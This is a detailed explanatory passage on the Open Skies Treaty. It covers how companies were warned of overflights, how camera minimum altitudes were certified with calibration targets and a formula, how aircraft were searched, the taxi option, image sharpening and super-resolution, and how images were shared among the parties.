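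In its pamphlet, the Defense Department advised companies to consider these details in combination. The size of the car park, the power supply and the cooling ponds each reveal little, but together they can fill the gaps in what a foreign intelligence service already knows. The department told contractors on secret programmes to assess their risks carefully, and every company to check whether an overflight could expose its trade secrets.

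Early in 1994, eight years before the treaty entered into force, the On-Site Inspection Agency posted thousands of packages to defence contractors and offered them a free warning service. Companies that wanted the service sent back details of their sites for a database. When a foreign team proposed a route, a computer program calculated which sites the sensors could cover, at what resolution and when. An automatic system alerted those sites by telephone, fax or pager. The first message went out at least 96 hours before the flight, and later ones reported changes to the route, the aircraft's imminent departure and the end of the mission.

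The agency explained the service with a story about a fictional company, Defense Tech, whose manager first hears of the treaty just before an outdoor test of a prototype. The security officer signs the company up for the warnings so that it can plan its tests around the flights.

Because the treaty fixes each sensor's capabilities, a government can calculate in advance what images of a site will show, whoever flies over it. One of NATO's early arguments against sharing the images was that the Warsaw Pact states would learn from them how visible their forces were and improve their camouflage. According to the Senate committee, the published limits weakened this argument because those states could work out their forces' visibility themselves.

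The committee expected most precautions, such as moving an object indoors or stopping an activity for a few hours, to be cheap. But postponing a major test or exercise could be expensive. Some sites might also suspend radio communications, in case the aircraft carried illegal listening equipment.

Opinions differed on the danger to ordinary trade secrets. The US government focused on military bases and the defence industry. The Senate committee thought a loss of commercial secrets was unlikely at such low resolution, but urged officials not to ignore the risk. Heric, Lucas and Devine were more worried, and wrote that the images might help competitors copy sensitive industrial processes. Since most of these processes take place indoors, a competitor would probably learn more about a plant's size and activity than about how its machines work.

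Outdoor tests remained the activity most exposed to observation. *The Open Skies Treaty and How to Be Prepared for Unexpected Guests* (ClearanceJobs, 2019) reminded Americans with security clearances that foreign observers could watch any test held in the open, and that few people knew the treaty was still in force.

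## How was a camera shown to be no sharper than allowed?

Because a camera records coarser detail from higher up, the parties to the Open Skies Treaty could use almost any good aerial camera, as long as they agreed on the lowest height from which it was allowed to take pictures. In the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, the 30-centimetre limit on film cameras applies "at the minimum height above ground level".

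This height is the camera's minimum altitude, or Hmin. Resolution is roughly proportional to height, so a camera that resolves 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres has a minimum altitude of 2,000 metres. The lens, film and any filter all affect sharpness, so each combination has its own minimum altitude.

### A height for every camera

The parties could keep equipment of very different ages and quality. Some of the first film cameras used 1970s technology, according to *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023). The heights in the table come from the first official tests, in 2002, and appear in UNIDIR's history. Where the table gives a range, the aircraft had several combinations of lens, film and filter. The ten states in the Pod Group, including Canada, France and Italy, shared one set of sensors in a pod carried by a C-130 transport aircraft.

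| Aircraft | Minimum altitude, vertical camera | Width of strip | Minimum altitude, panoramic camera | Width of strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2,950–3,150 m | 4.4–4.7 km | 1,200 m | 6.6 km |
| Hungary | 1,972–2,993 m | 3.0–4.4 km | None | None |
| Pod Group | 1,210–1,950 m | 1.8–2.9 km | 3,810–5,050 m | 20.9–28.0 km |
| Russia | 1,210–3,103 m | 2.8–5.5 km | None | None |
| Ukraine | 1,073–2,993 m | 2.5–7.1 km | None | None |
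| United Kingdom | None | None | 854 m | 12.2 km |
| United States | 1,456–2,104 m | 2.2–3.1 km | 4,698–11,101 m | 9.9–23.4 km |

Every camera in the table produces pictures of about the same sharpness at its minimum altitude. A better camera reaches that sharpness from higher up, where it covers a wider strip of ground. The American panoramic camera covered a strip more than twice as wide from 11,101 metres as from 4,698. The treaty made the detail in the pictures equal but not the area they covered. UNIDIR's history notes that the negotiators could have limited the width of the strip instead, and infers that they cared more about recognising activity at particular places than about searching large areas.

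The parties also used height to set a minimum quality for cameras on aircraft that a host supplies under the taxi option. The Dutch government's treaty series printed the official text of this rule, Decision 4 of the Open Skies Consultative Commission, in *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim* (Tractatenblad, 2002). The host's panoramic camera must resolve 30 centimetres from at least 8,000 metres, so the host cannot meet this requirement by flying a poor camera low. The host's three framing cameras must resolve 30 centimetres from somewhere between 1,000 and 2,600 metres.

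Aerial photographers normally want the sharpest picture they can get. *When better resolution is not good* (1996), a US Air Force paper, explains that engineers working under the treaty instead had to hit a set resolution exactly, in changing weather and flight conditions.

### The calibration target

To find a camera's minimum altitude, the crew photographs a calibration target. The treaty's annexes, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, require the target to have groups of at least two black bars with a white bar between them. All the bars in a group have the same width, which differs from group to group. The white must reflect at least five times as much light as the black.

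The German target was spray-painted on folding aluminium sheets and had 19 pairs of black bars. The bars in the widest pair were 50 centimetres across, and those in each following pair were 0.891 times as wide as those in the pair before. The width therefore halved every six pairs, reaching 6.25 centimetres in the last. Near the treaty's limit, the widths were 35.4, 31.5, 28.1 and 25.0 centimetres.

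After the flight, technicians develop the film and place the negative on a lit surface. Ten inspectors from different countries examine it through a magnifier, and each independently picks the narrowest pair of bars they can still see as separate. The inspector's reading is the width of one bar in that pair, following the treaty's working definition of resolution. The team discards the highest and lowest readings and averages the other eight, so one inspector who has poor eyesight or has been told to distort the result can hardly change it. If six of the eight inspectors choose the pair with 25.0-centimetre bars and two choose the pair with 28.1-centimetre bars, the result is 25.8 centimetres.

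The target also has two large panels, one black and one white, for measuring contrast. Bars are easier to separate when contrast is high, so the same camera seems sharper over a bright, clean target than over a faded one or through haze. Inspectors therefore need to know the contrast in the picture itself.

Film complicates this measurement because its darkness is not proportional to the light that reached it. Before the flight, technicians expose a strip of the same film to 21 known amounts of light. They use the developed strip to draw a curve that relates darkness to light. They then measure how dark the two panels are on the negative and use the curve to calculate how much more light came from the white panel than from the black one.

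### The formula

Decision 3, the source of the working rule for resolution, also contains the formula for the minimum altitude:

Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ Hi × (La / Li) × (Ka / Ki)^m ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hmin | Minimum altitude above the ground, in metres | The result |
| n | Number of passes over the target | At least 5 |
| Hi | Height of the aircraft above the ground on pass i, in metres | Measured |
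| La | Agreed ground resolution | 30 cm |
| Li | Ground resolution read from the image taken on pass i, in centimetres | Measured |
| Ka | Agreed contrast | 0.4 |
| Ki | Contrast in the image taken on pass i | Measured |
| m | Exponent that sets how strongly contrast affects resolution | 0.45 |

The sign Σ means doing the calculation in brackets for each pass and adding up the results. Dividing by n gives their average.

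Contrast here, which specialists call modulation, is a number between 0 and 1. If the white panel sends C times as much light to the film as the black panel, the contrast is (C − 1) / (C + 1). It is 0 when the panels look identical and 0.5 when the white one is three times as bright. The agreed value of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The exponent of 0.45 comes from laboratory tests of several camera lenses.

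Suppose an aircraft photographs the target from 2,000 metres, and the inspectors read a resolution of 25 centimetres at a contrast of 0.5. This is sharper than the treaty's limit of 30 centimetres, so the aircraft must fly higher. Multiplying the height by 30/25, or 1.2, gives 2,400 metres. But the contrast of the bars was higher than the agreed 0.4, which made the camera look sharper than it otherwise would have. To correct for this, the height is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 raised to the power of 0.45, or about 0.904, which gives a minimum altitude of about 2,170 metres. The other passes give slightly different heights, and the average becomes the official figure.

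The agreed contrast had a large effect on what the cameras could show. The treaty's annexes let the commission choose any value from 0.23 to 0.6 by 30 June 1992, and it adopted 0.4 on 29 June. In the example, the minimum altitude would have been about 1,690 metres with a value of 0.23 and about 2,600 metres with 0.6. The same camera would have recorded details about a third smaller from the lower altitude than from the higher one, although the treaty's limit would have been 30 centimetres in both cases.

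For the same reason, the formula implies that a camera at its minimum altitude can separate bars about 24 centimetres wide when the white bars are five times as bright as the black ones.

### Seven days of certification

The parties test each type of aircraft with its sensors in a joint event called a certification. The state that owns the aircraft gives the others at least 60 days' notice. The event lasts up to seven days. Unless the parties agree otherwise, no more than 40 people may take part, with at most four from any one party. At least 14 days beforehand, the owner sends the participants a description, photographs and operating instructions for each sensor.

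The participants first examine the aircraft on the ground, for up to three periods of eight hours. The owner must open compartments and remove panels where necessary, demonstrate the sensors, and hand over its own test results showing how resolution changes with height. The participants may take measurements and notes, which the owner has no right to review.

In clear daytime weather, the aircraft then passes the target at least five times with each combination of camera, lens, film and filter, at the height where the owner expects that combination to resolve 30 centimetres. For a vertical or panoramic camera, it flies directly over the target and parallel to it. For an angled camera, it flies to one side, so that the target appears in the nearest part of the picture, where the camera is sharpest. Visitors may inspect the target to check that it meets the specifications and watch technicians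 unseal and develop the film.

Everyone who takes part then analyses the results and prepares a joint report. If they cannot agree on the report, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they do. A state that sends people can therefore block these flights by refusing to agree. States that stay away have no right to reject the report, and if no other state takes part, the owner carries out the test flight and writes the report alone.

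These rules give states an incentive to attend, because a minimum altitude set too low or too high could harm them. If it is too low, the aircraft's owner can take sharper pictures of its neighbours than the treaty allows. If it is too high, the owner can use the taxi option to make visitors fly in an aircraft that produces poorer pictures than they are entitled to. Having both potential observers and potential hosts present makes it harder to bias the altitude in either direction.

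The owner pays for the certification, including one valid test flight. Visiting states pay for their own travel, and for meals and accommodation up to a fixed daily amount. A state that wants extra flights pays for them.

Either side can request a shorter test on an ordinary mission. The aircraft flies an oval pattern over a target with the cameras it will use on the observation flight. The test can add up to 24 hours to the visit, according to Clear and Block's history.

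### Trials before the treaty was in force

The signatories practised certification during the long wait for ratification, with early trials of American and Ukrainian aircraft. UNIDIR's history describes a German trial in June 1997 as probably the first really comprehensive one, and the first to follow the rules strictly.

The German aircraft was a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner that had belonged to East Germany's government. Twenty countries wanted to send observers, and the organisers had to select 40 people according to the countries' flight quotas. The observers received the technical documents in English and Russian four weeks in advance. The organisers split the observers into three groups, which took turns at the aircraft in Cologne, the film laboratory at the same airfield and the target at Mendig, about 80 kilometres away.

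On two days, the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours. The crew changed cameras, films and filters between passes. They used different films for high and low altitudes, coloured filters to suit the state of the air, and degradation filters, which deliberately make the picture coarser, for flying lower. At Mendig, observers measured the target's contrast with a hand-held light meter. Technicians developed the film overnight while other observers watched. Ten observers then read the negatives and ten read the video images.

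The participants accepted all 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and altitude. Germany benefited little from this, because the aircraft collided with an American military transport over the South Atlantic in September 1997. Everyone on board both aircraft died.

In August 2001, aircraft from Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took part in a joint trial at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich. Each combination of equipment made five passes at its expected minimum altitude. The Hungarian and Ukrainian aircraft also flew 15 per cent below and above that height to show how resolution changed with altitude. Every combination performed as expected, but the trial exposed a problem with the targets.

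The organisers had laid out a German target and a French one. The two gave minimum altitudes that differed by 20 per cent because their bars were spaced differently, which corresponds to about 6 centimetres of resolution at the treaty's limit. A camera with a minimum altitude of 2,000 metres on one target would have a minimum of about 2,400 metres on the other. UNIDIR's history recommends that the parties agree on a single type of target. In December 2001, they instead confirmed that each state could specify the target used for its certification.

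The official certifications took place in Germany, the United States, France and the United Kingdom between April and July 2002. All the scheduled aircraft passed. The parties accepted one test of the Pod Group's sensors on a single C-130 as valid for all ten states in the group. They also agreed on a way to admit more than 40 participants. The parties allowed digital cameras only after four years of discussion and tests. These cameras also go through certification, with the same 30-centimetre limit, as the Russian Foreign Ministry has pointed out.

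### Radar, infrared and video

Inspectors test a radar differently because its resolution does not depend on how high the aircraft flies. They measure the resolution itself and check that it is no finer than three metres.

The radar's target is a set of corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Each one sends a radar pulse straight back to the aircraft and appears in the image as a bright spot. Under Decision 7, nine identical reflectors stand in a square of three rows, 100 to 120 metres apart. The aircraft flies past to one side.

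Each reflector appears in the radar image as a blurred spot. A computer fits a smooth curve to the spot's brightness and measures the curve's width where the signal has fallen to 0.707 of its peak. It does this along the flight path and at right angles to it, and averages the results for the nine reflectors. To check the method, the inspectors calculate the width for one reflector with a more exact technique. If the two results differ by more than five per cent, they use the more exact technique for all nine.

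A second row of at least twelve reflectors, each stronger than the one before, shows whether the radar records strong and weak echoes in proportion. If a strong echo overloads the radar, the top of the curve flattens and the spot looks wider than it should, which makes the radar seem coarser than it is. Inspectors use the row to correct for this.

The signatories developed this method partly by testing it. In October and November 1992, aircraft from Denmark, Russia and Canada flew three very different radars over specially designed targets in Hungary. The commission adopted Decision 7 on 10 December.

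Infrared scanners and video cameras have minimum altitudes, as film cameras do, and in October 1994 the commission agreed on how to calculate them. For an infrared scanner, an aircraft carries it over a pattern of warm and cold bars at a range of heights. In 2004, according to UNIDIR's history, further tests were still expected to make this procedure simpler and clearer.

### Keeping the aircraft at the right height

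A minimum altitude is a height above the ground, but an aircraft's altimeter measures air pressure. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) sets out how to convert one into the other.

The crew begins with the highest ground beneath each leg of the route. If a leg crosses a hill 300 metres above sea level and the camera's minimum altitude is 2,170 metres above the ground, the aircraft must fly at 2,470 metres above sea level. The crew then corrects for temperature. Pressure falls more slowly with height in warm air, so an altimeter reads too low on a warm day. If the forecast is 10 degrees Celsius above the standard temperature for that altitude, the altimeter should show about 2,380 metres when the aircraft is at 2,470. The crew may also need to correct for the day's air pressure, by about 8 metres for each hectopascal of difference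 from the standard value.

Because the crew plans for the highest ground, the pictures are coarser everywhere else on the leg. A valley 1,000 metres below the hilltop would appear at a resolution of about 44 centimetres. A hill to one side of the route can appear sharper than planned, because the crew considers only the ground directly below, and the hill may be closer to an angled camera than the minimum altitude allows. If the host thinks the terrain would cause a breach of the limit, it can propose changes to the mission plan.

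Air traffic rules often require aircraft to fly at set altitudes. The crew may then choose the nearest set altitude above or below the calculated one, provided the difference is no more than 150 metres. Larger differences are allowed above 8,100 metres. The resolution after this rounding must still be within 5 centimetres of the limit, between 25 and 35 centimetres.

For most cameras, the rounding uses up only part of this tolerance. A difference of 150 metres changes the resolution by about 2 centimetres for a camera with a minimum altitude of 2,170 metres, but it would change it by more than 5 centimetres for the British camera, whose minimum altitude is only 854 metres. The British camera's crew would therefore have to stay closer to the calculated height. UNIDIR's history describes the range of 25 to 35 centimetres more broadly, as an allowance for the uncertainty of measuring altitude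 by air pressure.

### Haze, cloud and training

Haze weakens the contrast between black and white, which the formula corrects for. It also blurs the bars by scattering light from one patch of ground into the image of the next. In 1994, the specialist D. G. Armstrong warned that the formula might not take enough account of the state of the air. American test data later showed that it described the US cameras well in clear weather. The requirement to certify in clear weather therefore ensures that the formula is used where it works best.

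Certifying a camera in clear weather guards against setting its minimum altitude too low. If inspectors measured it on a hazy day and did not fully correct for the haze, they would approve an altitude from which it would take pictures sharper than the limit in clear air. After a clear-weather certification, haze on an observation flight can only make the pictures coarser, so the observing party loses detail.

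The formula also treats resolution as strictly proportional to height, which is not always true. The test flights 15 per cent above and below the expected height help show whether a camera departs from this rule.

Cloud was a more practical difficulty. A camera with a minimum altitude of 2,000 metres is useless when the cloud base is at 1,500, because the crew may not use it below the cloud. Coarser film or a degradation filter lets the crew fly lower, but the camera then covers much less ground. A filter lowered the minimum altitude of the Pod Group's panoramic camera from at least 3,810 metres to 786, and the strip it covered narrowed from about 21 kilometres to 4.3.

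The procedure also demanded considerable skill. UNIDIR's history lists the accurate calculation of minimum altitudes among the treaty's weak points, because it required complicated steps and extensive training. Some rules in the commission's guidance document for testing sensors proved impractical to follow, and some countries' film laboratories probably did not meet its standards. Hungary and Romania were willing to let each other take pictures of any sharpness, so they avoided these problems with a separate agreement on flights over each other's territory, which has no resolution limit or minimum altitude.

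### Reading by eye or by computer

A computer could read a calibration target faster than ten inspectors, and UNIDIR's history describes a test of this. Researchers took a digital video image of the German target from 900 metres. The tenth pair of bars was the narrowest that could be separated by eye, which gives a resolution of 17.7 centimetres.

For the automatic measurement, the researchers built an exact model of the target in software. The program estimated the size of a pixel on the ground and the amount of blur, then simulated the image they would produce. It adjusted both estimates until the simulation matched the real image as closely as possible. The final simulation differed from the real image by three per cent and gave a pixel size of 17.3 centimetres, which the researchers took as the resolution.

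The two results differ by only 2 per cent, but the comparison is weaker than that suggests. The closeness was partly luck, because one inspector reading the target by eye could not have reported any figure between 17.7 centimetres and the neighbouring bar widths of 19.8 and 15.7. The program also measured pixel size and assumed that the camera could separate bars one pixel wide, while the inspector judged the bars directly. The comparison used only one image.

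Automatic measurement would still be more precise and easier to repeat. A person can read resolution only in steps of about 12 per cent, the difference between one bar width and the next, although averaging eight readings and several passes reduces the error. Inspectors also differ in eyesight and experience.

UNIDIR's history nevertheless recommends software only as an addition to reading by eye, because the visual method may be credible precisely because it is simple. An inspector from any country can see whether two bars on a negative are separate, and people who disagree can look at it again together. To trust a program, the inspector's government would have to examine its code and confirm that the same code ran on the day, or else rely on the state that supplied it.

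The radar test suggests that this advantage has limits. Nobody can judge by eye where a signal falls to 0.707 of its peak, yet the parties accepted a computed result. They had specified every step of the calculation, from the shape of the reflectors to the curve the computer must fit, so each state could repeat it on its own equipment. With both the visual and computed methods, no party has to take another's word for the answer.

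## How did the parties guard against hidden sensors and later sharpening?

Certification established how sharp a declared camera was, but not whether the aircraft would carry undeclared sensors on a later mission or whether its owner would sharpen the pictures on a computer afterwards. The parties guarded against hidden equipment by searching the aircraft and watching the crew. They could not watch what another government did with its copy of the film, so protection against sharpening had to be built into the pictures themselves.

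### Searching the aircraft

The parties certify only one aircraft of each type, with one set of sensors. On an ordinary mission, the host's inspectors have to confirm that the aircraft matches the certified one and carries no forbidden equipment. They have up to eight hours, and the owner's escorts accompany them. They may bring X-ray and ultrasonic imaging equipment, passive infrared sensors, a data analyser and a 35-millimetre camera, so they can look behind a panel without taking the aircraft apart.

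Inspectors could also leave something on the aircraft, such as a listening device. Both sides therefore list every item the inspectors bring aboard, and the aircraft's owner checks afterwards that everything has been removed. If the host cannot show that its inspectors removed everything, the visitors may cancel the flight without using any of their quota.

If the inspectors find a changed sensor or a forbidden item that the owner cannot explain, the host may prohibit the flight, and the aircraft must leave promptly. The prohibited flight does not count against either side's quota. The host must send all the parties a written explanation within seven days, so a host that invented a violation to avoid a flight would have to defend it to all of them.

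A party that wants to add or replace a sensor must give 90 days' notice and have the new sensor certified. Under the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, any party that doubts a sensor after flying with it may ask for a demonstration flight the next time the aircraft is used. A demonstration flight is a short test over a calibration target, which either side can also request on an ordinary mission. Dunay and colleagues expected such requests to be rare, because the equipment would usually be unchanged since certification. If the host is not satisfied with a radar's performance in the test, it may forbid the visitors to use the radar and may also prohibit the whole flight.

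A hidden camera or infrared scanner needs an opening or window, which inspectors can find. A radio receiver is harder to rule out, because every aircraft has aerials and electronics for communication and navigation. The treaty bans equipment that collects or records radio signals except where the aircraft or its permitted sensors need it, so inspectors have to judge what each device is for.

### Covers, monitors and the route

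An aircraft on its way to an observation flight may cross countries that have not agreed to be photographed that day. Every sensor must therefore have a cover or other disabling device that can be removed or operated only from outside the aircraft, so that nobody on board can uncover a camera in the air.

Under Annex E of the treaty, both sides check the covers as soon as the aircraft arrives and again just before it leaves the country. If the observation flight starts from a different airfield, both sides also check the covers before the aircraft flies there. If the aircraft lands in a third country on the way, that country makes its own check. In the treaty's first years, an infrared scanner that was difficult to remove had to stay covered even during the observation flight, unless both sides had agreed to use it.

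During the flight, the host relies on its monitors. It may send two monitors and an interpreter, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. A small aircraft on a short flight has to carry only the first two monitors and the interpreter. The chief monitor may enter the cockpit, read the instruments, listen to the radio and speak to air traffic controllers, but may not interfere with the crew.

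Bad weather or a technical fault can force the aircraft off its planned route. If it drops below a camera's minimum altitude, the host may forbid the use of that camera. If it has to go more than 50 kilometres off the route, the host may forbid the use of every sensor beyond that distance. The host can therefore stop a crew from using a storm as an excuse to take sharper pictures or photograph places outside the plan.

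The crew may watch live images to check that the sensors work. According to Dunay and colleagues, the parties banned sending images to the ground so that no state could use the flight to aim an attack almost in real time. At least a day passes before the observing party receives the images, and by then mobile forces may have moved.

The ban on circling and repeated crossing still lets an aircraft pass directly over a base twice, from two directions. It limits the number of pictures less strictly than the flight path, because a vertical camera covers a strip several kilometres wide. Two parallel legs a kilometre apart can therefore both photograph the same building.

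### The taxi option

No search can prove that an aircraft contains nothing hidden. The Soviet military feared that other states would install prohibited sensors in their aircraft. According to Dunay and colleagues, the taxi option, under which the host supplies the aircraft, was decisive in winning the military's consent to the treaty. Under this option, visitors can hide a sensor only in their luggage. The host may examine the luggage too, and any item not on the authorised list goes into a sealed container until the visitors leave.

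Under the taxi option, the observing party faced the opposite risk, because it depended on equipment that the observed state chose and maintained. The demand for a full set of sensors on taxi aircraft was a response to this risk.

| | Observing party supplies the aircraft | Observed party supplies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Hidden or excessively sharp sensors | Weak or faulty sensors |
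| Who inspects | Observed party | Observing party |
| What they inspect | The whole aircraft and its sensors | The sensors and associated equipment |
| Sensors required | Any selection of the permitted types | Every permitted type, at full capability |
| The other side's role on board | Monitors watch the crew and sensors | Representatives direct the sensors and may operate them |

If the observing party operates the host's sensors itself, it can prevent deliberate mistakes by the host, but the host is then not responsible for poor results caused by how the observing party used them. The host's aircraft must be able to fly at least half the planned distance without refuelling. Otherwise a host could supply a short-range aircraft that spent much of the 96-hour visit on the ground.

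If a demonstration flight shows that the host's camera is too weak, the observing party may propose a different minimum altitude, wait for repairs or cancel without losing a flight from its quota.

A sensor failure during flight is harder to deal with. The observing party may end the flight early and decide whether it counts against the quotas, but if it does not count, the party cannot keep the images. A host with something to hide could arrange a breakdown just before the aircraft reached a sensitive base. The observing party would then have to choose between keeping an incomplete set of images and trying again later. Repeated breakdowns would look suspicious, but even one could give the host several extra days.

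After flights under the quotas began, Russia did not always insist on supplying the aircraft. Dunay and colleagues list a British flight over Russia in Britain's Andover in October 2002 and an American one in an American OC-135B that December.

### When a blurred picture can be sharpened

The treaty limits the resolution of the sensors, not of the pictures that a government later makes from their data. Whether the limits work therefore depends on how much detail a computer can recover from that data.

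Enlarging an image does not recover lost detail. Dunay and colleagues show an aerial picture of trucks that a computer enlarged five times, filling the new pixels with shades between those of the old ones. The trucks became easier to look at, but the enlargement contained no feature absent from the original.

Removing blur is different, because blur can spread detail out without destroying it. Suppose five pixels in a row should have brightness values of 0, 100, 0, 100 and 0, for two bright points with a dark gap between them. Blur leaves half of each pixel's light in place and moves a quarter to each neighbour. The camera then records 25, 50, 50, 50 and 25, and the gap disappears. But someone who knows these fractions, and that the ground on either side is dark, can write an equation for each pixel and solve them to recover the original values.

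The fractions are a simple example of a point spread function, which describes how far a sensor smears a single point of light. Every sensor also adds small random errors, called noise, and the calculation magnifies them. If noise changes the middle value from 50 to 51, the solution becomes 2, 96, 6, 96 and 2, and the two points are still clear. In a row of 99 pixels with the same blur, an error of 1 in the middle pixel would change its recovered value by 100, as much as the full brightness of a point.

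Dunay and colleagues conclude that sharpening works only if the point spread function is considerably wider than one pixel, the same across the image, and accurately known to the person doing the sharpening, and if there is little noise. When the blur is narrower than a pixel, hardly any light has spilled into neighbouring pixels, so there is almost nothing to restore. In the video image of the German calibration target taken from 900 metres, they measured a blur half-width of 0.48 pixels, close to the 0.5 of an ideal sensor. Sharpening could have increased the contrast of that image but not revealed new details.

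Pixel size sets a further limit that sharpening a single image cannot overcome. The table gives the best possible results for pixels 30 centimetres wide, with no noise, haze or lens faults.

| Width of each bar | Contrast that remains | Can the bars be told apart? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 cm | 81% | Reliably |
| 30 cm | 64% | Probably |
| 21 cm | 37% | Possibly |
| 15 cm | 0% | No |

A very good camera with 30-centimetre pixels might therefore show bars narrower than the treaty allows, which is a reason to test cameras on a real target rather than rely on pixel size.

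### The airliner experiment

Dunay and colleagues tested sharpening on an aerial image of a four-engined airliner at Nuremberg airport. Each pixel covered about 70 centimetres on the ground. They blurred the image on a computer, using a bell-shaped point spread function with a half-width of two pixels, or about 1.4 metres. This made the engines impossible to make out.

They first tried inverse filtering, which treats an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and strengthens each pattern by as much as the blur weakened it. This restored the blurred image completely. The method failed when they added 1 per cent noise, which is almost invisible to the eye. The blur had nearly erased the finest patterns, so strengthening them produced mostly noise.

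Wiener filtering strengthens a pattern less, or not at all, where noise is likely to be stronger than the image. The filtered image was clearly worse than the original, but all four engines were visible again.

The experiment was easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers had created the blur and knew it exactly. An observing party would have to measure its camera's blur, but it could do so fairly well because the calibration target also shows how the camera smears light. A host would be wise to assume that others can undo part of any uniform blur, even in a slightly noisy image.

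### Making a picture permanently coarser

A crew that flies lower than usual because of cloud has to make its pictures coarser by removing detail in a way that nobody can reverse. Blurring the pictures evenly does not achieve this, as the airliner example shows.

For digital images, Dunay and colleagues recommend reducing the number of pixels as well as blurring. If a computer replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with a single pixel of their average value, the pairs 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 50 and 50 all become 50, and no calculation can show which pair was there before. This averaging leaves half as many measurements as unknown values, whereas the blurred row in the earlier example still had five measurements for five unknowns.

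Making an image coarser protects the host only if no sharper version survives. If a camera stores the full image and then makes a coarser copy, its owner can go back to the original. The camera must discard the detail before it stores anything, and inspectors must be able to confirm this. The same problem would arise with power and network measurements in a data centre.

Film has no pixels to remove, so crews use optical degradation filters. Dunay and colleagues write that such a filter must either blur the picture unevenly or add enough noise to prevent sharpening. Russia asked for the filters made for Germany's framing camera and had them tested extensively in a laboratory, which confirmed that the degradation was irreversible.

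This is fairly good evidence, because Russia expected others to photograph its territory and had a strong reason to look for a weakness. But Dunay and colleagues do not describe the methods, and the tests can only have covered the sharpening techniques of the time. In principle, the owner of a filter that blurs unevenly could also shine a point of light through each part of it, measure the blur there and correct each part of the picture separately. Noise and missing pixels are safer, because even someone who knows exactly how the filter works cannot recover the lost detail.

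### Combining several images

The 2004 analysis by Dunay and colleagues deals with sharpening one image at a time. Super-resolution, which means making an image with finer detail than the sensor recorded, can also combine several images of the same place.

Two pictures taken from slightly different positions can together locate a bright patch of ground more precisely than either could alone. Suppose one patch in a row of six has a brightness of 100 and the rest are dark. A camera with large pixels averages patches 1 and 2, patches 3 and 4, and patches 5 and 6, so the image is 0, 50, 0 whether the bright patch is number 3 or number 4. In a second picture, taken after the aircraft has moved slightly, the pixels cover patches 2 and 3, and patches 4 and 5. This image is 50, 0 if patch 3 is bright and 0, 50 if patch 4 is bright.

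This method recovers real detail because the second image contains a measurement that the first lacks. It works only if the camera has moved by a fraction of a pixel, the analyst can work out exactly how far, and nothing on the ground has changed. Using more images also reduces noise, which makes it easier to remove blur afterwards. Averaging four images halves the noise. But adding images cannot restore a pattern that the lens erased completely.

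Combining images therefore weakens the protection that comes from removing pixels. An Open Skies flight provides some images to combine, since its photographs overlap and the aircraft may pass the same place twice. Flights in later years add more, but differences in shadows, seasons and buildings make these harder to combine. The ban on circling keeps the number of images of any one place low for still cameras.

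Video may be a larger gap. Suppose a video camera records 25 full frames a second, each covering 200 metres along the flight path, from an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second. Every point on the ground stays in view for two seconds and appears in 50 frames. Inspectors who read the resolution from one frame may underestimate the detail that all 50 can show together. A new agreement based on digital sensors would need to limit the number of images as well as the sharpness of each. Inspectors could check the combined resolution by merging all the images of a calibration target and reading the bars in the result.

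### Detail that a computer invents

Learned super-resolution needs only one image. Engineers train a neural network on many pairs of pictures, each a coarse and a sharp version of one scene, until it can produce a plausible sharp version of a new coarse picture. The results can look far more convincing than those of Wiener filtering.

The network does not solve the problem of averaged pixels. A pixel of 50 may still be the average of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 50 and 50, and the network fills in whichever was most common in similar pictures during training. If most tanks in those pictures had an ordinary gun, it will tend to draw an ordinary gun on a blurred tank, even if the real tank has a new gun of a different width. The treaty's resolution limit was meant to protect this kind of detail, and a trained network cannot recover the detail if the coarse image contains no trace of it.

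Such a network may still help an analyst recognise a known type of vehicle. The coarse image shows the length of the hull and the position of the turret, which the network can compare with thousands of examples. Experienced analysts similarly recognise military trucks in images that are officially too coarse to show them. Learned methods are therefore likely to make familiar equipment easier to identify at a given resolution, while unfamiliar modifications remain hidden.

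They also make false accusations more likely. A sharpened picture may show a missile launcher where the original has only a few grey pixels, and an official who sees only the sharpened version cannot know this. Making the sharpened picture coarse again and comparing it with the original is a useful check, but an invented launcher can pass it, because many different sharp pictures produce the same coarse one. Running several networks trained on different pictures is more informative. If the launcher appears in only some of the results, the original does not contain enough information to show it was there.

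## Who received the images?

The observing and observed parties both receive the same images from an observation flight, and every other party to the treaty may buy copies. The Soviet Union demanded this arrangement in 1990. Thirty years later, Russia threatened to leave the treaty unless the other parties promised in writing not to share the images with the United States, which had just left. They refused, and Russia began to withdraw.

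### From flight to copy

The observing and observed parties receive the images first. If the camera produced a single negative, the observing party keeps it and the observed party may take a first-generation duplicate, a copy made directly from the original. Film loses some sharpness with each copying, so a copy of a copy would show less detail.

If the aircraft carried two identical cameras and produced two negatives, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses one of them. If the side that supplied the aircraft secretly fitted one good camera and one poor one, it would probably end up with the poor film.

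Under the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, both sides also check the copying. Every roll carries a strip of 21 grey steps for measuring contrast, and officials examine it on both the original and the duplicate. A careless or dishonest laboratory would therefore find it hard to pass off an unclear copy.

The side that did not supply the aircraft may choose between a finished radar image and the raw echo data. Raw data take more work, but they let a state build the image with its own software instead of trusting the other side's. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, inspectors check the software that converts digital camera data into a format all parties can read.

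Other governments use the mission report to decide which images to request. Suppose Germany has flown over Ukraine and Portugal wants some of the pictures. Within a week of leaving Ukraine, Germany sends every party a report giving the route, the weather, and when and where each sensor was running. Portugal picks the stretch that interests it and asks Germany for copies, naming the sensor and the type of film or tape it wants. Portugal pays an agreed price and must tell Ukraine about the request. Ukraine therefore knows what the German team photographed and which governments have asked for copies.

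### The Soviet demand for equal access

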